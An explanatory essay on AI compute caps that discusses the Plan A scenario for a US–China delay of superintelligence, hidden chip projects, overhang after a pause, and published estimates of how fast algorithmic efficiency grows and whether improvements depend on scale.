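In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how governments could use such a delay. They call their recommendation Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other and put off superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe.

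The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the enforcement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can see what the other side is doing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips.

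Companies keep training new models in these data centers, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the most capable humans. Large numbers of AI systems at that level then work under guard on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

Under Plan A, the monitored data centers keep growing, and regulators slow the discovery of new algorithms rather than freeze computing power. But the algorithms that companies do find become public almost at once, along with their code and experiments. Only the models' parameters, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items stay secret.

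The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives several reasons for this openness. Outside experts could check companies' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors immediately got them too. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, since a researcher can memorize an algorithm and leave with it. The supplement concedes that secret projects would benefit from the published research, but it treats bad regulation as the greater danger.

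So Plan A works only as long as a dangerous model takes more computing power than someone can hide. Alexander writes that once academic-grade hardware is enough, the two countries can no longer verify a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander also doubts the agreement would last indefinitely. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. For both reasons, Alexander wants the countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

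### How efficiency helps hidden projects

Better methods help a hidden project just as they help a developer under a fixed cap. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as many operations today as the hidden project can perform, and the project gets every improvement. As in the table, it closes the gap in 3.9 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year and in 7.7 years at half that exponential rate. Inspectors who found nine-tenths of the hidden chips would add only 1.3 years at the faster rate. Slowing the research by half doubles the whole period, which helps explain why Plan A puts so much weight on restraining algorithms. A thousandfold margin would last a decade only if efficiency grew no faster than about twofold a year.

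A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably acquire between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The median estimate was equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, which does not account for the chance that inspectors find them later.

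At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100s perform about 1.9 × 10^28 operations a year. That is nearly 200 times 10^26, the level that training for most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A hidden project of this size could easily repeat such training runs if it had the methods and data. Plan A therefore depends on dangerous models needing far more computing power than today's best models do, or on hidden researchers making slow progress.

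According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* questioned how the model behind such estimates treats radically different designs. The commenter pointed out that the leading company in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop its most advanced system, and that the missing chips could perform that many operations in about two years. A partial answer in the discussion is that sudden leaps to designs that need far less compute than the frontier uses seem to have been rare.

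Publishing algorithms makes the margin shrink faster. The transparency supplement gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders: 67% if nearly all research is public, 47% if companies release only filtered reports but researchers can come and go, and 14% if researchers must stay inside a sealed site. If these shares apply to the exponential rate of progress and the hidden project discovers nothing itself, a thousandfold margin would last 5.8, 8.2 or 28 years with sixfold annual gains in the monitored labs. Halving the rate of progress in those labs would double each figure, so the margin would last about 12 years with nearly all research public.

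Some critics want to restrict research as well as hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on giant data centers would no longer help. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearances work with advanced methods, under joint American and Chinese supervision. Someone replying on the project's side warned that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but left open a stricter plan if governments were willing.

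Another participant saw a different weakness in this proposal. Keeping an extremely efficient algorithm from the public would exclude most potential cheaters. But if officials from both countries knew of the algorithm, their governments, which are the best equipped to cheat, could each run it secretly without the other being able to tell.

The danger from hidden projects also depends on when the deal starts. One of the scenario's authors wrote under *Additional research for Plan A* that such projects are much more worrying if governments wait until AI is already accelerating its own development. This author thinks the scenario's timing is acceptable but that an earlier start would be better.

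### Overhang and the jump after a cap

Developers who reach a limit may keep accumulating what it stops them from using. This reserve, called overhang, could cause capability to jump when the limit ends.

Different rules leave different resources unused. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a limit on how well models may predict text. Under such a limit, developers would accumulate better algorithms that they could not fully use. If a rule instead moved computing power from research to serving users, developers could later move it back. Delays in releasing finished models leave the models' capabilities unused. Rivals may steal unused algorithms even while the limit holds.

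AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple scenarios for what happens after a pause. In one, a lab catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. According to the post, the truth is probably somewhere between them.

Suppose a government freezes only the size of training runs for three years, while developers keep buying chips and improving their methods at the growth rates used above. By the end, efficiency has grown 216-fold, and so has the effective compute of the largest permitted run. Developers also have 125 times as much computing power as at the start. When the cap ends, they can train a model with 27,000 times the original effective compute, the same as they would have reached without the cap. The jump from 216-fold to 27,000-fold takes only as long as the training run, whereas it would have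 taken 1.4 years at the normal pace.

If the government had frozen the stock of chips instead, developers would have no reserve of computing power to release. They would start again from 216-fold at most, and from less if the chip shortage had slowed their research. Some overhang could remain as money and new chip designs, but factories would need time to turn these into working data centers.

A jump in capability could make AI more dangerous than steady progress would. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrived. So a pause could delay the danger but leave people less prepared for it.

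Larsen and colleagues reply that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. In the three-year example, developers reach the 1,000-fold level after three years instead of two, but then pass through the levels above it very quickly. The extra year is worth more if researchers can solve safety problems on weaker models, and less if they need experience with the dangerous ones.

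Larsen and colleagues add that governments may never release the whole reserve at once, because they may keep the limits or lift them gradually. If the government in the example raised its cap fivefold each year after the pause, effective compute would again grow 30-fold a year, but from a lower starting point. Gradual lifting works only while developers obey the rules, because a company that breaks them or a country that leaves the agreement can use its reserve immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better algorithms, so that a smaller reserve builds up.

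Plan A does this, but creates a large reserve of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan pauses software progress around 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, developers could restart their research with 10,000 times as much compute. By the formula Tadepalli uses, this would make software progress about 63 times as fast, even without more labor. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that scale, but a much smaller speed-up would still leave governments little time to react.

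Larsen has suggested studying a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which would leave less to release and might be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario already prefers this approach. Under the contributor's "Plan A*", research would continue, but heavy restrictions on chip supply would slow it. The contributor thinks this could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases.

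That is much longer than the delays in the table. If a dangerous capability is a 1,000-fold efficiency gain away, delaying it by 15 years requires holding efficiency growth to 1.6-fold a year, and delaying it by 30 years requires holding growth to 1.3-fold. Restricting chips would have to slow research to a quarter or less of the exponential rate that produces sixfold annual growth, and keep it that slow for decades.

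## How fast AI needs less computation for the same result

How long a cap restrains AI depends largely on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the main estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because data are limited, and partly because some researchers estimated the compute needed to train a model while others estimated the price of running one. How fast other models catch up with the best ones is also a poor measure of how fast the best models improve.

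### A scaling law with a time term

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much capability should have grown from additional compute alone and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the part of economic growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything researchers overlook or measure badly.

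The standard reference is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted a formula of this form:

L = L₀ + (u / N^m) × e^(−pt) + (v / D^n) × e^(−qt)

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the amount of text it learned from and t the time in years. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, which the main version of the formula sets to zero because there was too little data to estimate it. The constants u, v, m and n describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The formula adds the time terms to an ordinary scaling law. If p and q are above zero, a newer model predicts text better than an older one of the same size that learned from the same amount of text.

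Better methods therefore have the same effect as a larger model and more text. For a given loss, the number of parameters needed falls by a factor of e^(p/m) each year and the amount of text by e^(q/n). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two savings multiply:

yearly gain in efficiency = e^(p/m + q/n)

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (interval: 1.8- to 6.3-fold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range.

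The estimate covers only pretraining, and the formula cannot separate better algorithms from better data. The formula also treats all developers as equally efficient at any one time, which is clearly wrong. Anson Ho, who co-led the study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and cited Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Updated data have also widened the confidence interval, which now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

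### Estimates from newer models

Tests of text prediction leave out much of what people now want from AI, but most other tests become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using overlaps between the benchmarks that different models took. It then relates a model's capability to its training compute:

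capability = k × ln(operations) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the study compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with two model families. The average estimate of k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

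This result depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra compute helps and is estimated from only 12 models. The smaller k is, the more of the progress must come from better methods. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold gain each year, whereas Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold, and the range across the three model families is 1- to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7-fold, but this probably understates the gain, because some of the effect of better methods is counted as coming from compute.

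*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of benchmarks, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

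Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about seven times as much text on the benchmarks, so the extra computation needed to use the model offset some of the savings from training.

Drawing a trend line through only a few records can produce absurd results. At one score, Scher's line implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

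Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove Scher's result. Both companies were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for weaker methods, so any efficient model that later matched them would look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

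Shah accepted that the claim was wrong, but thought this was still a large drop from removing two models. Shah also argued that the method overstates progress because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and newer models do more computation when they answer. Shah still agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

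### Falling prices

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, but this is weak evidence about a cap on training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. It had earlier found rates from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These are prices for running finished models. They fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, even if training takes as many operations as before.

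In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. The price of a given level of performance from leading models fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models anyone may download and run, since companies offering these can charge little more than their costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year, which is close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues, though theirs was for a different activity.

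A developer can train a small model on much more text than usual, which takes more operations but produces a model that needs little computation to run. Such a model lowers prices without loosening a cap on training. Under a limit on energy or chips, however, reducing the computation needed to run models frees capacity that developers can use for training.

| Estimate | Data | What falls | Rate per year |
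|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Training compute for a given capability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Lowest training compute for a given score | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices from 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model, without hardware and competition | 3-fold |
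| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Costs of reaching benchmark scores | Cost of running a model, all causes | 13-fold |

After reviewing most of these studies, Anson Ho's best guess was that the computation needed for the same result falls 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, a fixed cap on computation allows the equivalent of ten times as much computation after one year. The same change takes 3.3 years at 2-fold a year and seven months at 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research than all the model's other inputs combined.

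### Why catch-up and frontier progress matter differently

A cap on compute can stop others from matching an existing model only until catch-up progress lowers the compute needed to the level of the cap. If the cap is a tenth of the compute that the model took, this takes about nine months if the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, or 2.1 years if it falls 3-fold a year.

The rate at which AI training becomes more efficient also determines how soon a small hidden computer could train a dangerous model. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 operations per second, at 40% utilization, completes about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If the computation needed for the same result fell 3-fold each year, it would take about ten years before the card could train a model that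 now requires 10^26 operations within a year. At 20-fold, it would take less than four.

Such long extrapolations may fail, though. The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain that large in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

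Catch-up rates are less useful for a capability that no model has reached, because developers at the frontier lack the advantages that followers have. Followers know the goal is achievable, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leading model's outputs.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough estimate of how fast the best AI models would have improved if training compute had not grown. On its scale, they actually improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, a 0.55-unit improvement would have taken a little under two years instead of one, assuming that developers kept finding better methods at the same pace.

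Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that compute mattered much more at the frontier. They compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. They estimated that the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, enough to account for the whole improvement. The top model at the end of the period was GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, the results exaggerate the role of compute.

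Better methods saved more compute below the frontier. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. But the compute that major developers needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold over the same period, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. On these figures, a cap on compute would hold back new capabilities much more than it would stop old ones from spreading.

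Since early 2025, however, the size of training runs has probably mattered less at the frontier than Mertens and colleagues found for the years before. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on later training stages for a smaller model. Anthropic has since set records with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

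### Learning from a stronger model

Followers catch up so quickly partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. These outputs are often much better training material than raw text. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers usually leave the teacher's training out of the total, so the saving looks like a gain in efficiency.

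A cap on everyone's training computation would remove part of this advantage. Anson Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation can help developers reproduce the best existing capabilities with less computation, but it doesn't let them reach higher capabilities with the same 10^25 operations. Catch-up rates measured while the leaders kept training larger teacher models therefore overstate how fast capability would grow under a universal cap.

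The cap would have to cover the teacher models, though. Models trained before it took effect could still serve as teachers unless the government also restricted their use. If only one country set a cap, its developers could use larger foreign models as teachers. A developer can also avoid needing a larger teacher by having a permitted model reason about a problem for a long time, then training a new model to give the same answer quickly. The long reasoning also takes a lot of computation, but a cap on training may not cover it.

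Nobody knows how much of the measured catch-up progress comes from distillation. The *Rosetta Stone* study left distilled models out of its main estimate, and including them changed the rate only from about 6-fold to 5-fold a year. But developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation, so both samples probably contained some distilled models, and the small difference does not show that distillation matters little.

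### Better data or better algorithms

A 10-fold improvement every year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient between the two models, yet their designs are broadly similar.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain comes from data, and Ho thinks this explains much of it. Developers used to train on messy web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mix carefully and add text written by other models for the tasks the developers care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and the data supplier Surge AI has had more than $1 billion in revenue. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data raised efficiency about three times as much as better model designs did.

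Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, which also fits this account. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of what synthetic data can achieve. Some of that advantage may be narrow, however, because developers can aim synthetic data at the kinds of questions in benchmarks.

A cap on research compute might slow work on data less than it slows the search for new algorithms, because companies can pay human experts to write better examples without using more chips. Filtering data and generating it with other models still take computation, so a broad cap would slow data work somewhat.

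Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes the common estimates that training becomes 3- to 4-fold more efficient each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses about 4-fold, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds that implausible and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, its engineers may have to work hard just to keep utilization from falling. If they call this work algorithmic progress and also count the new chips as growth in compute, they count the same improvement twice.

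Byrnes divides progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning algorithms:** probably less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.
- **Longer inputs:** techniques that let models work with much more text at once. They are important but hard to express as a gain in efficiency.
- **Engineering for particular hardware:** perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, but with a ceiling, since utilization cannot exceed 100%.
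- **Data:** expert-written examples, better filtering and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the 3-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues found in running costs.
- **New kinds of ability:** changes such as training models to reason at length or to work with images, which a single efficiency figure does not capture well.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and data for 8. Under a cap on computing operations, mainly the algorithms and data would help, because they reduce the operations needed for the same result. Together they would give a 40-fold reduction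 over seven years, or only about 1.7-fold a year.

This split is a guess, and Byrnes has no experience training language models. Methods that help only at large scale would also contribute little to a model as small as nanochat. Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5-fold to about 10-fold after readers commented on an earlier version.

One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists further improvements that Byrnes may have undervalued. Muon, a newer way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, roughly halves the compute needed by itself. The reply also notes that Gopher, a family of models from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, without distillation or synthetic data. But Gopher is the oldest of the three, so the comparison is better evidence of differences between developers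 than of steady progress over time.

Byrnes's low figure for core algorithms also leaves out many improvements that a developer under a cap could still use. In Anson Ho's table of estimates, the first models trained to reason at length were roughly 10 times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. On those tests, that gain is about as large as the total Byrnes credits to core algorithms since the Transformer.

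## Whether better algorithms can be found and used with little computation

A cap on computing operations can slow algorithmic progress in two ways. It may prevent researchers from running the experiments that lead to a better method. Or they may find the method but gain little from it, because it is much better only in training runs larger than the cap allows. The Transformer shows why these are separate problems. The experiments behind it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017, which a single H100 could now perform in little more than a day, but much of its advantage over older designs appears only in far larger models.

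### What 36 improvements cost to discover

The best evidence on how much computation it takes to find better algorithms is Barnett's 2025 study of 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips where the paper gave enough detail.

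Nine of the improvements took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to show that they work. The others took from about 2 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the number grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

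Barnett then counted how many of the improvements that researchers had made could still have been developed under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This count gives every improvement equal weight, though some are more valuable than others. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and 21 of the 36 improvements in Barnett's table took less than that to develop. But 12 of those 21 are mathematically equivalent to older methods. They save time or memory, or let many chips work together, without increasing the capability gained per operation, so they would do little for a developer under a cap on operations. Some would also be useless to anyone with only a few chips. One technique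 for spreading a model across a cluster took almost no operations to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

The 15 improvements above the GPT-2 level include some of the most valuable. One is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text. Another is DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network process each piece of text. Each took more than 10^23 FLOP to develop. But the Transformer brought a larger gain than either and took little compute to discover. Barnett did not measure how much each improvement helped, so the study cannot show what share of progress the cap would have prevented.

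The result for eight H100s is less certain, because Barnett could identify the hardware for only 23 of the improvements. The other 13 include most of those that required the largest amounts of computation. A patient team could also do a lot with eight H100s, which at 40% utilization could repeat the Chinchilla experiments in about a year.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished exploration and later tests on larger models, so the researchers must have used more compute than the table shows. But they may not have needed the extra compute. Barnett expects that researchers with less of it would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

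These uncertainties matter for strict caps on research, but much less for the limits of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP per training run that governments usually discuss. All 36 improvements together took less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so these limits would have blocked none of them.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with scale

Even if researchers can discover a method with little computation, it may not help much at the scale a cap allows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to explain the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the trend from Ho and colleagues implies.

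They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Changing the position of normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, had the largest effect: the model needed 1.87 times as much compute. Replacing AdamW, the standard method of adjusting parameters, with a simpler one required 1.67 times as much, and using an older way of encoding word order required 1.44 times as much. The remaining swaps each required less than 1.2 times as much.

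The improvements also helped less in combination than expected from these figures. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes gives a predicted 3.6-fold gain in efficiency for a modern Transformer over one resembling the 2017 original. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the gain was only 1.3-fold. They suspect that modern components work best together, so replacing just one lowers efficiency by more than that component adds on its own.

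They then compared the modern Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, mixture of experts and better ways of splitting up text brings the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

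Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted curves of this form:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, a is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. It is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. Setting the two losses equal gives:

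Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large.

The Chinchilla correction also matters more at large scale. Developers had followed a rule from 2020 that put most additional compute into larger models, whereas the Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and training text at similar rates. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the correction reduces the compute needed very little at 10^20 FLOP, by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and by a factor of roughly 100 at 10^26. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

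Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget they assumed for 2023. At that scale, all the improvements together make training 3,360 times as efficient as it was in 2012. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

The LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation is long. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Large LSTMs may also look worse than they are because researchers have spent little effort tuning them. Anson Ho raises a different objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale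 does.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, a developer capped at 10^26 FLOP would keep the gains it already has, including the Transformer's full advantage at that scale. But the advantage would stop growing, and researchers have counted that growth as new progress in past measurements. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency seems to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't rise when compared with ordinary Transformers.

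*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, which amounts to:

capability = T × min(A, T)

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Better methods raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until developers can afford larger training runs. The paper suggests that one reason progress might look like this is that researchers have little incentive to seek methods that need more compute than anyone has, and couldn't test them.

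### Improvements that work at small scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also studied which improvements need scale. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large training runs. To test the distinction, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied training efficiency, so a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

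| Change | Expected to need scale? | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Attention is the step in which a Transformer relates pieces of text to one another. FlashAttention computes it faster without changing the result, while multi-query and sparse attention simplify it.

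The results show that developers with little compute can still find useful improvements. They are weaker evidence about large scale, because the two model sizes tested are so close together. Neither of the methods that should need scale improved efficiency, and the combined gain from the other three roughly halved when the model doubled in size. The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, so its efficiency should have been above 1.

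In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that compute-dependent methods have produced perhaps 99% of the efficiency gain. The study, which Josephson co-wrote, estimates from published results that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain and rotary encoding only a 1.7-fold gain. Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an AI-driven intelligence explosion, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and pointed out that progress had not slowed even though few training runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s perform about 10^23 operations in a month, about as many as the Chinchilla experiments took.

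Some improvements become less useful as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers, including AdamW. Many of the reported gains over AdamW disappeared once the researchers tuned AdamW properly, and even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the speedup was about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters. But experiments have produced conflicting results, and how well researchers tune AdamW can change the measured speedup factor by 0.2 to 0.3.

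Careful data selection may also help small models most. Patel and Han's experiments showed a larger gain from data than from model design. They think a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can tolerate more of it, and filtering too strictly would leave developers with too little text to train on. Under a low cap, developers could therefore still benefit from some of the improvements that have mattered most at small scale.

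### Progress with compute held constant

The most relevant measure for a cap is how fast efficiency rises when training runs stay the same size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates this from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers.

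Patel and Han estimated progress more directly, in experiments using up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that public methods and data together became 1.57 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about five years, compared with 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually. But the experiments did not cover synthetic data, new text from human experts or reinforcement learning after pretraining, so total progress at a fixed scale was probably faster.

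Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs may work better than its supporters have assumed, and that they have less reason to ban research as well. The case is stronger if the gain from mixture of experts also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated that gain as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies that found it grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

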